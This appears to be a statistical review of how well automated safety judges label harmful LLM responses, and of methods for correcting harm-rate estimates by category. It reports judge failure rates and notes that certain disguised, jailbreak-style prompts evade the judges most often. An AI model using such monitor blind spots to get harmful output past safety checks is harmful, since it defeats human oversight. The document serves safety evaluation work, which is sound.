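ShieldGemma is more likely to be the judge that is wrong about fraud. The researchers ran it with four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none is specifically about fraud. If people would have judged at least 5% of the fraud responses harmful, ShieldGemma caught at most about 5% of those harmful responses. This doesn't show in its average across all 20 categories because it flagged so many responses about weapons.

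Kappa between pairs of these judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Each figure covers all the responses, so it doesn't show that the disagreement is concentrated in certain categories.

### Where judges disagree with reference labels

Gao compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses, 45% of which people had called harmful. One judge was a classifier trained for this benchmark, and the other three were small general-purpose language models given a short prompt. The specificities and flag rates below follow from Gao's published figures.

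| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 3% |

The same responses would appear 3% or 53% harmful depending on the judge. Gao didn't tune the prompts, which may explain some of the low sensitivities, and larger models may do better. Gao also doesn't break the results down by category, so they show how much the choice of judge matters but not whether any one judge is more reliable in some categories than in others.

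*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results by category. Its Chinese-language benchmark has 538 plain prompts and 8,877 disguised ones, which reword the plain prompts in 21 ways to get past a model's safety training. Four models answered every prompt, giving 37,660 responses in seven categories, and seven judges marked each response.

Most of these responses were labeled only by language models. Three models labeled each response, and a fourth decided when they disagreed. Experts reviewed 20% of the unanimous cases and 40% to 80% of the others, and their labels replaced the models'. If all three models made the same mistakes, most of those mistakes would remain in the labels.

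Measured against these labels on the disguised prompts, the judges' sensitivity ranged from 23% to 64%, and their false-alarm rates from 3% to 69%. By category, though, Yang and colleagues report only the conflict rate, the share of responses on which a judge differs from the reference label. For a harm rate $p$,

$$\text{conflict rate} = (1-\text{sensitivity})\,p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p).$$

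The conflict rate rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category when the prompts were disguised. This is not strong evidence that disguises confuse judges, because the harm rate also rose, from about 2% to 20%, which would have caused a large rise in conflicts even if the disguises had no effect on the judge. On disguised prompts, WildGuard had a sensitivity of 23.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, which gives a conflict rate of 17.9%. With the same error rates on the plain prompts, its conflict rate would be about 4.5%.

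Differences in conflict rates between categories have the same problem. On disguised prompts, the categories' average harm rates ran from 18.3% to 23.6%. Even if WildGuard's error rates were the same in every category, its conflict rate would range from 16.6% to 20.5%. The two categories with the most conflict, sexual content and a mixed group called "Other", also have the highest harm rates. For six of the seven judges, the conflict rates on disguised prompts lay between 14.2% and 23.6%, so most of the spread could come from unequal harm rates and differences between the judges.

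PolyGuard's specificity, by contrast, seems to differ greatly between categories. On plain prompts, its conflict rate was 32.1% for unethical content and 94.6% for violence and terrorism. So few of these responses were harmful that the conflict rate is close to the false-alarm rate. An average category covers 38 separate points of the written policy, each tested with two prompts and four models. Even if each point counted as only one independent case, a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

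A judge can also differ from the reference because it applies a different policy. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model correctly translates a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures. Their policy counts this as unsafe because the translation repeats the message without a warning. One judge passed it and another flagged it. Many companies' policies would probably allow the translation, so a low score on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean a judge would do badly under a different policy.

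### Errors that depend on the model and the test

The largest set of human labels comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares 6,642 labels, on responses from four models to 100 harmful requests under five test conditions, with the verdicts of four judges. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

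Judge accuracy varied with the model that wrote the responses. On undisguised requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for those from Gemma-27B. No condition was hardest to judge for every model. As Fiedler found with Gemma and Qwen, error rates measured on one model may not apply to another.

These accuracies are far below the 90% that Gao found for the same classifier, probably in part because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. This saved effort, but it removed most of the easy refusals and kept the harmless responses that judges mistake for harmful ones. People found only 22% of the flagged responses harmful.

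This effect can be strong. In an invented example, one judge wrongly flags 60 of 1,000 harmless responses and a second wrongly flags 50, with 30 flagged by both. The second judge's specificity is 95% overall but only 50% among the 60 responses that the first judge flagged. So these labels show that judges do badly on the hard cases, but they don't show the judges' sensitivity or specificity on all responses.

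The judges' average accuracy also varied between six categories of harm. But with 100 requests, a category has only about 17 on average, so a few difficult ones can lower its accuracy noticeably. Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 easiest requests, much higher than on the full set. A category with low accuracy may just contain more of the hard requests.

Schwinn and colleagues also checked whether agreement between judges is a sign that they are right. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but usually wrong, and a majority vote can't fix mistakes that most of the judges share. When the other three judges were all wrong, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. If the judges' mistakes were independent, the fourth would have been about as accurate as usual.

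### How a kappa of 0.86 can hide weak categories

These results seem to conflict with AIR-Bench 2024, where Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 between their judge and people. The judge, GPT-4o, scored whether each response refused the request, using a separate prompt for each of the 314 categories. People checked these prompts and sometimes edited them. An earlier study with one fixed prompt reported a kappa of 0.69. Category-specific instructions may well have helped, but we can't tell by how much because the two figures come from different data.

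A kappa of 0.86 is an average over 314 categories, so the judge could still be no better than chance in some of them. Suppose that every category has the same number of yes-or-no labels, that half the labels in each are harmful, and that the judge flags half the responses in each. The overall kappa is then the average of the category kappas. A kappa of 0.92 in 294 categories and 0, or chance agreement, in the other 20 would give an overall kappa of 0.86.

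The overall kappa can be higher than the kappa in every category. For example, a hypothetical judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.43 in a category with a 5% harm rate, and the same kappa in one with a 95% harm rate. If the two categories are of equal size and are merged, half the responses are harmful, chance agreement falls to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.80. Part of the merged score reflects the judge's ability to tell the two categories apart, which doesn't help estimate the harm rate within either one.

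Refusal rates in AIR-Bench differ widely between categories. Claude 3 Sonnet refused over 90% of the requests for automated decisions on social scoring but under 20% of those on housing. A kappa computed over all categories is higher partly because of such differences.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues took their prompts from AIR-Bench, including its categories for regulated advice and automated decisions. Their near-zero alpha suggests that these categories need their own check against human labels. It is compatible with the 0.86, because they used a general judge prompt and compared judges with one another.

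### Other reasons why categories look different

A judge can look worse in one category because of the type of prompts in it, even when the subject of the harm makes no difference. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, two of the 21 ways of disguising prompts produced about a quarter of all the harmful responses to disguised prompts. No judge caught more than 14% of the harmful responses to one of these disguises, or more than 27% of those to the other.

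Suppose a judge catches 70% of ordinary harmful responses and 10% of harmful responses to a difficult type of prompt, whatever the category. If difficult prompts produce a tenth of the harmful responses in one category and half in another, the judge's sensitivity will be 64% in the first and 40% in the second. A correction for the judge's errors in these samples has to allow for that difference. But the difference would disappear if both categories had the same mix of prompts, so it doesn't show that the judge is worse at detecting one kind of harm.

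Human mistakes can have a similar effect. Suppose that, measured against a careful panel's verdicts, a judge is perfect, while human labellers miss 10% of harmful responses and wrongly mark 2% of harmless ones as harmful. At a harm rate of 5%, the labellers would mark 6.4% of all responses as harmful. Of these, 4.5 percentage points are truly harmful responses, which the judge also flags, and 1.9 points are harmless ones, which it correctly does not flag. The judge's apparent sensitivity would be 4.5/6.4, or 70%. With the same judge and labellers, it would be 94% at a harm rate of 25%.

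Human labeling errors can make a judge's sensitivity appear to change with the harm rate, even though the definition of sensitivity doesn't involve that rate. The problem is worse if some categories are harder for people to label, as misinformation may be. Schwinn and colleagues reviewed 90 of their contractors' labels and agreed with 95% of them, which is reassuring overall but is weak evidence about any one category. If two people label the same responses in each category, evaluators can at least see where people often disagree.

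### How many labels it takes to find a difference

Even with perfect human labels, small samples make judges look uneven. Suppose that a judge catches 8 of 10 harmful responses in one category and 5 of 10 in another. Fisher's exact test asks how often a gap at least this unlikely would occur if the sensitivities were equal. It keeps the totals fixed, with 13 responses caught and 7 missed, and counts the ways to divide them between the two categories. The chance of 8 or more catches in the first category is

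$$\frac{11{,}340 + 2{,}100 + 120}{77{,}520} \approx 0.175.$$

A gap in the other direction is equally likely, so the p-value is 0.35. Gaps this large are common when a judge is equally good in both categories.

The test would probably miss a real difference too. If the true sensitivities were 80% and 50%, samples of 10 would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 13% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires roughly 40 harmful responses per category by the usual approximation, or about 45 for Fisher's test. Finding 40 harmful responses in a random sample takes about 800 human labels per category if the harm rate is 5%, and 4,000 if it is 1%.

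As with harm rates, when there are many categories, a judge is likely to look unreliable in some of them by chance. If a judge's sensitivity is 70% in all of 20 categories, and each category has 10 harmful responses, at least one category would show a sensitivity of 40% or lower in about 62% of evaluations, and at least one would show 90% or higher in about 96%. Testing only the categories with the highest and lowest observed sensitivity would therefore make chance differences look significant.

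It is better to start with one test of all the categories together. If category $i$ has $h_i$ harmful responses, of which the judge catches $d_i$, and $\bar s$ is its sensitivity over all of them, the test statistic is

$$X^2 = \sum_i \frac{(d_i - h_i\bar s)^2}{h_i\,\bar s(1-\bar s)}.$$

Large values of the test statistic suggest that the judge's sensitivity differs between categories. With small counts, evaluators can estimate the p-value by shuffling the category names among the harmful responses many times and finding how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the original. This assumes that the responses are independent. If several come from the same prompt, evaluators should shuffle the names among prompts instead, keeping each prompt's responses together. A high p-value doesn't prove that sensitivity is equal, because with 10 harmful responses per category the test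 may miss large differences.

The same test works for specificity, using the judge's false alarms on harmless responses. Harmless responses are much easier to find, but much smaller differences matter. In the earlier example, a drop in specificity from 94% to 90% doubled the corrected harm rate. Evaluators need about 720 harmless responses per category to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

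## How to estimate a judge's errors category by category

If a judge's error rates differ between categories, two categories with the same flag rate can have very different harm rates. In this invented example, a judge flags 10% of the responses in each of three categories.

| Category | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flag rate | True harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 80% | 95% | 10% | 6.7% |
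| Self-harm | 50% | 95% | 10% | 11.1% |
| Harassment | 80% | 90% | 10% | 0% |

If the categories are equally large, the judge's overall sensitivity is 61% and its overall specificity is 93%. Correcting each category's flag rate with these figures gives an estimated harm rate of 5.9% in every category. That is exactly the average of the three true rates, so checking the overall rate would not reveal the errors in the category estimates. Using the same correction for every category also keeps the categories in the order of their flag rates, so it can't fix a ranking that is wrong because the judge's error rates differ between categories.

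Evaluators could instead estimate the judge's error rates separately in each category, or partially pool them.

### Two harmful responses per category

Estimating a judge's error rates separately for each category requires many labels. At a harm rate of 5%, 40 random labels contain only about 2 harmful responses. With 2 harmful responses, the observed sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even if the judge catches both, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 16% to 100%.

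Evaluators can estimate specificity more precisely from the 38 harmless responses, but still not precisely enough. If the judge wrongly flags 2 of them, the Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 1.5% to 17.3%. With a flag rate of 10%, any false-alarm rate above 10% would give a negative estimate of the harm rate.

### Labelling by verdict

Evaluators can estimate the harm rate without knowing the sensitivity or the specificity. They run the judge on all the responses in a category, then draw one random sample from the flagged responses and another from the unflagged ones, and people label both. With $f$ for the flag rate,

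$$\text{harm rate} = f\,q_1 + (1-f)\,q_0,$$

where $q_1$ is the harmful share among flagged responses and $q_0$ is the harmful share among unflagged ones. Medical researchers call $q_1$ the positive predictive value and $1-q_0$ the negative predictive value. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* notes that these are the quantities one would like to know when measuring infection rates, but that they are often difficult to measure accurately. Safety evaluators have an easier job, because they keep the unflagged responses and can label a random sample of them at any time.

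Suppose the judge flags 10% of responses, and people find 10 of 20 flagged responses harmful and 0 of 20 unflagged ones. The estimated harm rate is $0.10\times0.50+0.90\times0$, or 5%. But with only 20 unflagged responses checked, the true share of harmful responses among the unflagged could be as high as 13.9%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Because 90% of all responses are unflagged, this would add 12.5 percentage points to the harm rate, bringing it to 17.5%. The judge would then have caught only 29% of the harmful responses, although it seems to have caught all of them in the sample.

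The usual standard error gives no warning of this. Its formula is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{f^2q_1(1-q_1)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-f)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{n_0}},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of labels in the two groups. The second term is zero when people find no harmful unflagged responses, which leaves a standard error of only 1.1 points. To limit the possible contribution of the unflagged responses to 1 point, people would have to label about 270 of them and find none harmful.

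The best split gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its human labels, a rule known as Neyman allocation. If 1% of unflagged responses are harmful, the best split of 40 labels is about 14 flagged and 26 unflagged. The standard error is then 2.2 points, compared with 3.7 from labeling 40 random responses without a judge. The more harm a judge misses, the more labels should go to the responses it did not flag. If 5% of unflagged responses are harmful, the best split is 8 flagged and 32 unflagged.

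Evaluators don't know beforehand how much the judge misses, so they might use its confidence scores to decide how to divide the labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on 19 question-answering systems, where people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They sorted each system's answers into ten groups by an automatic score and gave more labels to the groups where the scores implied more uncertainty. This reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, compared with giving each group labels in proportion to its size. For one system it increased the error by 71.7%. The scores implied that the evidence nearly always supported the answers in that system's top group, so the group got 5 labels instead of 25, but people had rejected 23% of those answers.

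A safety evaluator who trusted a judge's confident passes would take the same risk. Splitting the labels equally between flagged and unflagged responses is a reasonable start. In the example with 1% harm among unflagged responses, an equal split has a standard error of 2.3 points, almost as low as the best split's.

### A second judge may miss the same responses

Labelling unflagged responses is tedious because nearly all of them are harmless. Having a stronger judge search them for missed harm would be easier.

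In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the harm missed by one judge would be caught by others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to avoid harmful responses, using the verdicts of a commercial safety judge called Jev as the training signal. Two people then labelled 200 responses from the end of training. Ten responses that Jev had confidently passed received a final human label of harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of the ten. Two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the other nine.

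This is weak evidence on its own. The two people often disagreed (kappa 0.21), and they never agreed that any of the ten responses was harmful. Some of the ten may be borderline cases that a different reading of the policy would allow. Training against Jev may also have removed the more obvious harm and left mostly cases that are hard for any judge.

The team's test on an existing benchmark avoids some of these problems. Of 267 responses that humans labeled harmful, Jev confidently missed 30 and Llama Guard 3 missed 29. The two judges had 15 misses in common, but would have had only about $30\times29/267$, or 3, if their misses were independent. Evaluators who assumed independence would underestimate the number of harmful responses that both judges miss by a factor of more than four.

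A second judge can also flag harmless responses. The audit included 60 responses that Jev confidently passed but another judge, Qwen3Guard, flagged. The final human label was harmful for only 13% of them. A second judge is still useful for dividing the responses the first judge didn't flag into a riskier and a safer group, as long as people label a random sample from both.

### Partial pooling of sensitivity and specificity

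Epidemiologists faced a similar problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and only 1.5% of the tests were positive. If the test's specificity had been 98.5%, false positives alone could have produced that result. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) reanalyse the data in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*.

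*Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* uses an estimated specificity of 99.5% (95% interval 98.8% to 99.8%) and an estimated sensitivity of 81.8% (64.2% to 91.0%). The interval for sensitivity is about 27 times as wide, but the uncertainty in specificity affects the corrected infection rate more. The corrected rate ranges from 0.4% to 1.6% across the specificity interval, but only from 1.1% to 1.6% across the sensitivity interval.

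Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, used a hierarchical model in which both error rates can vary from one experiment to another. A safety evaluator can treat categories like those experiments. If category $i$ has harm rate $p_i$, and the judge has sensitivity $s_i$ and specificity $c_i$ there, a model of this kind is

$$\operatorname{logit}(s_i)\sim N(\mu_s,\tau_s^2),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(c_i)\sim N(\mu_c,\tau_c^2),$$

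$$f_i=s_i\,p_i+(1-c_i)(1-p_i).$$

The first line shares information across categories about the judge's error rates, and the second relates those error rates to each category's flag rate. Software fits both lines to the human labels and the judge's verdicts at the same time, so the interval for each harm rate includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

The earlier beta-binomial formula gives a rough idea of the effect. In an invented evaluation of 20 categories, the judge's sensitivity averages 75% and its specificity averages 95%. The prior for sensitivity counts as much as 10 harmful responses, and the prior for specificity as much as 100 harmless ones. In one category, the judge flags 10% of responses. The 40 labeled responses in that category include 2 harmful ones, both of which the judge missed, and 38 harmless ones, 5 of which it flagged.

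| Error rates | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 75% | 95% | 7.1% |
| Separate | 0% | 86.8% | 24.0% |
| Partially pooled | 62.5% | 92.8% | 5.0% |

Under the separate error rates, the judge appears to flag harmless responses more often than harmful ones, so the 24% is meaningless. Partial pooling gives a more sensible result, but it depends on the assumed weights of 10 and 100. With two harmful responses per category, we can hardly test the weight of 10 against the data. If that weight is right, the earlier formula implies that the variance of the observed sensitivities should be $1+1/(10+1)$, or 1.09, times what it would be if the true sensitivities were equal. With 20 categories, chance alone typically changes that ratio by about 0.3.

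How much to pool sensitivity is therefore mostly the analyst's choice. The Santa Clara analysis had the same difficulty. According to *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), a narrower interval would require extra assumptions about the sensitivity and specificity in that experiment.

Partial pooling is most dangerous when a judge misses almost all the harm in one category, as ShieldGemma may have done with fraud, for which it had no specific policy. Suppose a category has a 10% harm rate and the judge has a specificity of 95% but catches only 5% of harmful responses. It flags 5% of all responses, the same as its false-alarm rate. A correction that uses the 95% specificity then gives a harm rate of zero, whatever the pooled sensitivity. A random sample of 40 human labels would contain about 4 harmful responses and contradict that estimate.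 Evaluators who know that a judge's policy leaves out a category should estimate the judge's errors in that category separately.

Evaluators who label by verdict can instead pool the harmful share among unflagged responses across categories. Suppose people label 20 unflagged responses in each of 20 categories and find 4 of the 400 harmful. If the evaluators give this 1% average the weight of 50 responses, the upper limit on the harmful share for a category with 0 out of 20 falls from 13.9% to 2.8%. The corresponding limit on what unflagged responses add to the category's harm rate falls from 12.5 percentage points to 2.5. But this assumes that the judge doesn't miss far more in that category than in the others, and 20 labels are too few to establish that.

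### Stratified PPI

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can also correct each category separately. Fisch and others introduced stratified PPI in 2024. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method divides the data into groups called strata and lets the weight on the judge differ between them. If the strata are harm categories, each category has its own tuned PPI estimate, with its own labels, flag rates and slope $\lambda$. The overall rate is the average of these estimates, weighted by category size.

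Sharing a slope across categories is much safer than sharing a sensitivity and specificity, because any slope fixed in advance leaves the PPI estimate unbiased, even in a category where the judge's errors are very different from those in other categories. Evaluators with 20 categories and 40 labels in each can therefore estimate one slope from all the labels, which is more stable than estimating a separate slope for each category.

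Each category still needs its own random labels, because stratified PPI doesn't use one category's harm rate to estimate another's. At a harm rate of 5%, an estimate from 40 labels alone has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Adding the earlier judge, with 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity, reduces this only to 2.9 points.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, propose a compromise between shared and separate slopes. Their method, LACE, fits a weight for each category, with a penalty that shrinks the weight towards zero when the judge's scores don't help. It can also combine several signals, such as judge scores and the model's own confidence. Across eight benchmarks, they report a relative efficiency of 2.7 to 11. By their formula, even 2.7 requires the signals to explain at least 63% of the variance in the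 human labels, compared with 30% for the earlier judge at a 5% harm rate. The benchmarks measured whether answers were correct, which may be much easier to predict than rare harm.

Correction adds little when the sampling already uses the judge's scores. After Liu and colleagues sorted responses into ten score groups and labelled a number from each in proportion to its size, even the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts and the responses are grouped by verdict, correction adds nothing, because every response in a group has the same verdict and PPI has no difference to correct. Liu and colleagues' data recorded people's preferences and whether evidence supported an answer, so the size of these gains for harm labels remains untested.

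### Repeated verdicts without human labels

Latent class models estimate error rates without human labels. They treat the true label as unknown and infer it from the pattern of several verdicts on each response.

Two judges don't provide enough information for this. Their verdicts on a response have four possible combinations, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns: the harm rate, two sensitivities and two specificities. *Estimating the number of probable new SARS-CoV-2 infections among tested subjects* deals with the same shortage by adding prior knowledge about two medical tests. It also assumes that the tests' errors are independent given a person's true status, because the tests work by different biological mechanisms. That assumption would be hard to defend for Jev and Llama Guard because they shared so many misses.

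Zhang and Martinez, in the 2026 version of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, instead ask one judge for several verdicts on each item. For a harm rate $p$, their model of the number of flags $k$ among $n$ verdicts on a response is

$$k\sim p\,\text{BetaBin}(n,\text{sensitivity},\rho)+(1-p)\,\text{BetaBin}(n,1-\text{specificity},\rho).$$

Each beta-binomial distribution has the stated average flag rate, and $\rho$ is the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same response. The model assumes the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. The model also needs at least five verdicts per response, because with four, two different sets of error rates can fit the data equally well.

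Zhang and Martinez tested seven open models as judges on 250 answers that people had marked correct or incorrect. On the set of 150 answers in which half were correct, the verdicts were so correlated that ten gave as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. A simpler statistical model that ignored this correlation was used to estimate the false-acceptance rate, which is the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepted. Its 95% intervals missed the true rate in all 42 test settings. When the correlation was included, the intervals for the share of correct answers contained the true value in about 90% of settings.

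The estimates were accurate only when the judge separated correct from incorrect answers well. The average error in the estimated share was 2.7 percentage points when Youden's index, $J$, was above 0.8, and 33.5 points when it was below 0.2. For $J$ between 0.5 and 0.8, the range that includes the invented judge from earlier, the average error was 4.6 points. An error of that size may be acceptable when half the answers are correct, but it is nearly as large as a 5% harm rate.

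Repeated verdicts also can't directly reveal a consistent miss. If a judge passes a harmful response ten times out of ten, that response has the same count as an obviously harmless one. The model can estimate the number of such misses only from the assumed shape of the two distributions.

Even a few human labels can help greatly. In settings where $J$ was about 0.16, labelling 5% of the items reduced the average error from 28.6 points to 3.0. Zhang and Martinez chose those items so that the share of correct ones was close to the true share, so the improvement would be smaller with randomly chosen items. They recommend PPI or a similar method when evaluators have a random labelled sample and only need an overall rate. The model also lets error rates depend on an item's known features, but the paper tests this with difficulty ratings, not harm categories.

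### Multicalibration

Some judges return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 30% of the responses with a score of 0.3 are harmful. But that 30% could be an average of 50% in self-harm and 10% in fraud. Multicalibration requires the scores to be approximately right within every group at every score level. A typical procedure uses human labels to find groups and score ranges where the scores are wrong, adjusts those scores and repeats the search.

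*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines this for a human label $Y$ (1 or 0), a judge score $f(X)$, a group indicator $g$ and a range of scores $I$. The average error over all responses, counting only those in the group and the score range, must satisfy

$$\left|E\big[(Y-f(X))\,g(X)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)\in I\}\big]\right|\le\alpha\sqrt{E\big[g(X)f(X)(1-f(X))\big]}.$$

If $K$ separate ranges cover all possible scores, adding their errors and dividing by the category's share of responses, $\pi$, gives a limit on the error in its harm rate:

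$$|\text{average score}-\text{harm rate}|\le K\alpha\sqrt{\frac{v}{\pi}},$$

where $v$ is the average of $f(X)(1-f(X))$ in the category. So, all else being equal, a category with a quarter as many responses has a limit twice as large.

The CallM paper tests the method on five datasets in which a judge predicts which of two answers people prefer. Median calibration errors fell by 64% for groups defined by the position of the answers, by 60% for groups defined by length, and by 46% for groups defined by whether an answer came from the judge's own model family. The method can search for such groups automatically, but supplying them reduced length-related errors by a further 32% on average. Evaluators should therefore give the method the category of each response.

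None of the five datasets tests how well the method estimates harm. One has 73,900 comparisons on safety-related prompts, but its labels record which answer was more helpful. The position-related error was 2.6% on that dataset, even with the groups supplied, and 12.5% on the smallest, which has 709 comparisons. Forty labels in each of 20 categories would total 800, only slightly more than the smallest dataset, and at a 5% harm rate only about 40 of them would record harm.

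## Combining judge scores with shrinkage

Even after evaluators correct for the judge's errors, the interval around a category's harm rate is still wide with 40 human labels, but shrinkage can narrow it. Evaluators first use the judge's verdicts to correct each category's estimate, then use its flag rates to predict the value that estimate should shrink towards.

### Two uses for the same verdicts

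In the invented category with 40 human labels and 1,000 other judge verdicts, tuned PPI gave a harm rate of 6.6% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Suppose this is one of many categories whose true rates have a standard deviation of 6.9 points, about the spread fitted to the eight invented categories earlier. In squared points, the sampling variance is 13.7 and the between-category variance is 47.6. The usual weight formula gives the category's own estimate a weight of 0.78, and the typical error after shrinkage is $\sqrt{0.78\times13.7}$, or 3.3 points.

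Evaluators can find a better target by fitting a regression across categories to predict the harm rate from the flag rate. If the true rates differ from these predictions with a standard deviation of only 3 points, the weight on the category's own estimate is $9/(9+13.7)$, or 0.40, and the typical error is 2.3 points.

| Method | Typical error | What the step assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.2 points | The labels are a random sample |
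| Tuned PPI | 3.7 points | The other judged responses come from the same population |
| Tuned PPI, shrunk to the common mean | 3.3 points | The categories are exchangeable, with a spread of 6.9 points |
| Tuned PPI, shrunk to a judge-based prediction | 2.3 points | The categories are exchangeable once the flag rates are known, with a remaining spread of 3 points |

The first two errors apply to this category. The last two are averages over many categories, so the error for any one category could be much larger. Calculating them also assumes that the spreads and the regression line are known, which is reasonable with a hundred categories but not with eight.

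This does not count the same evidence twice, because tuned PPI uses only the difference between the flag rate in the labelled sample and the flag rate in the larger pool. If the judge flagged 5 percentage points more in both, the PPI estimate would not change. The regression uses the overall level of the flag rate, which is new information.

In this example, the level is also the more valuable part. Shrinking the uncorrected human estimate towards the judge-based prediction gives a typical error of 2.4 points, and the PPI correction lowers it by only another 0.1. With both steps, estimates from 40 labels are about as precise, on average, as estimates from 128 labels without them.

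A remaining spread of 3 points is a strong assumption, because it requires the flag rates to explain about 81% of the variance in the true harm rates, a correlation of 0.90 across categories. If a judge had the same sensitivity and specificity in every category, its flag rates would lie on a straight line against the harm rates, and the regression could recover that line even if the judge's error rates were unknown. But if sensitivity were 80% in every category and specificity varied around 94% with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, the variation in specificity alone would leave a spread of 3 points. PolyGuard's specificity seemed to vary by tens of points between categories, so its flag rates would make a very poor target.

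### Prediction-powered adaptive shrinkage

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, combine the two uses in a method called PAS. It first computes the tuned PPI estimate $\tilde p_i$ and its variance $v_i$ separately for each category. It then moves each estimate towards the judge's average verdict $f_i$ on the unlabelled responses:

$$\hat p_i=w_i\,\tilde p_i+(1-w_i)\,f_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\omega}{\omega+v_i}.$$

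A single number $\omega$ controls the shrinkage in all categories. If it is zero, every estimate becomes the flag rate, and if it is very large, the PPI estimates do not change.

To choose $\omega$, PAS estimates the squared error that each value would produce. In category $i$, the estimate is

$$(2w_i-1)\,v_i+2(1-w_i)\,c_i+(1-w_i)^2(\tilde p_i-f_i)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the covariance between $\tilde p_i$ and $f_i$, which arises because the unlabelled verdicts enter both. The last term measures how far apart the two estimates are. Part of that gap is the judge's bias and part is sampling noise, and the other terms adjust for the noise. PAS averages this formula over all the categories and picks the $\omega$ with the lowest result.

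The formula is unbiased in each category but too noisy to use for a single category. In the 40-label case, the gap is 3.4 points, which is less than the standard error of the PPI estimate. If the evaluators relied entirely on the flag rate ($w_i=0$), the formula would estimate their squared error at about −1.4 squared points, but a squared error can't be negative. Averaging over many categories reduces the noise enough to make the formula usable. Li and Ignatiadis prove that, as the number of categories grows, the average squared error of PAS becomes at least as low as that of tuned PPI or the judge's averages, whichever is better.

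They tested PAS on star ratings for 200 food products and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups. They kept 20% of the human labels in each group and hid the rest. For the reviews, they used two versions of BERT, an older language model. One version was fine-tuned on reviews of other products. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

| Data and predictor | Human labels alone | Tuned PPI | Tuned PPI, shrunk to the common mean | PAS |
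|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, general BERT | 24.3 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 8.5 |
| Reviews, fine-tuned BERT | 24.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Galaxies, image classifier | 2.07 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

With the fine-tuned model, shrinking towards the model's averages nearly halved the error of tuned PPI, while shrinking towards a common mean did not reduce it. For the galaxy data, most of the gain came from the PPI correction. In a typical split, PAS was closer to the truth than human labels alone in 67% of the groups, and tuned PPI was closer in 68%, so PAS's lower average error did not come from improving more groups.

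An experiment with simulated data shows why the correction is needed. With a badly flawed predictor, shrinking the uncorrected human averages towards the predictions raised the squared error by 21% compared with using the human averages alone, while PAS, which includes the correction, lowered it by 21%.

The raw flag rate is a questionable shrinkage target for harm rates, though. If true rates average 7.5% across categories with a spread of 6.9 points, the judge with 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity gives flag rates that are about 4 points too high on average. When each PPI estimate has a standard error of 3.7 points, the best weight on the flag rate is still about 0.41, so the published harm rates would average 9.2% instead of 7.5%. Regressing harm rates on flag rates removes this shared bias, so it seems a better choice for safety evaluations. PAS also provides no intervals. Li and Ignatiadis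 suggest building them from the robust intervals of Armstrong and others, whose coverage holds only on average across categories.

### Learning a better score from other categories

Evaluators who need a valid interval for each category can share information about the judge across categories without shrinking the harm rates. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) does this by recalibrating the judge's scores. For each category, its first method, GREPPI, uses the human labels from all the other categories to fit a curve that converts a judge score into an expected human label. It then applies PPI to the converted scores, using the category's own labels. If the curve is wrong for that category, those labels still correct the average error, but the interval becomes wider.

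Converting the judge's scores can reduce the large-sample variance of tuned PPI only if the conversion is nonlinear. Tuned PPI already multiplies the scores by the best slope, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the estimate. Any conversion of yes-or-no verdicts is linear because there are only two possible scores, so evaluators who have only these verdicts gain nothing from conversion except a steadier estimate of the slope.

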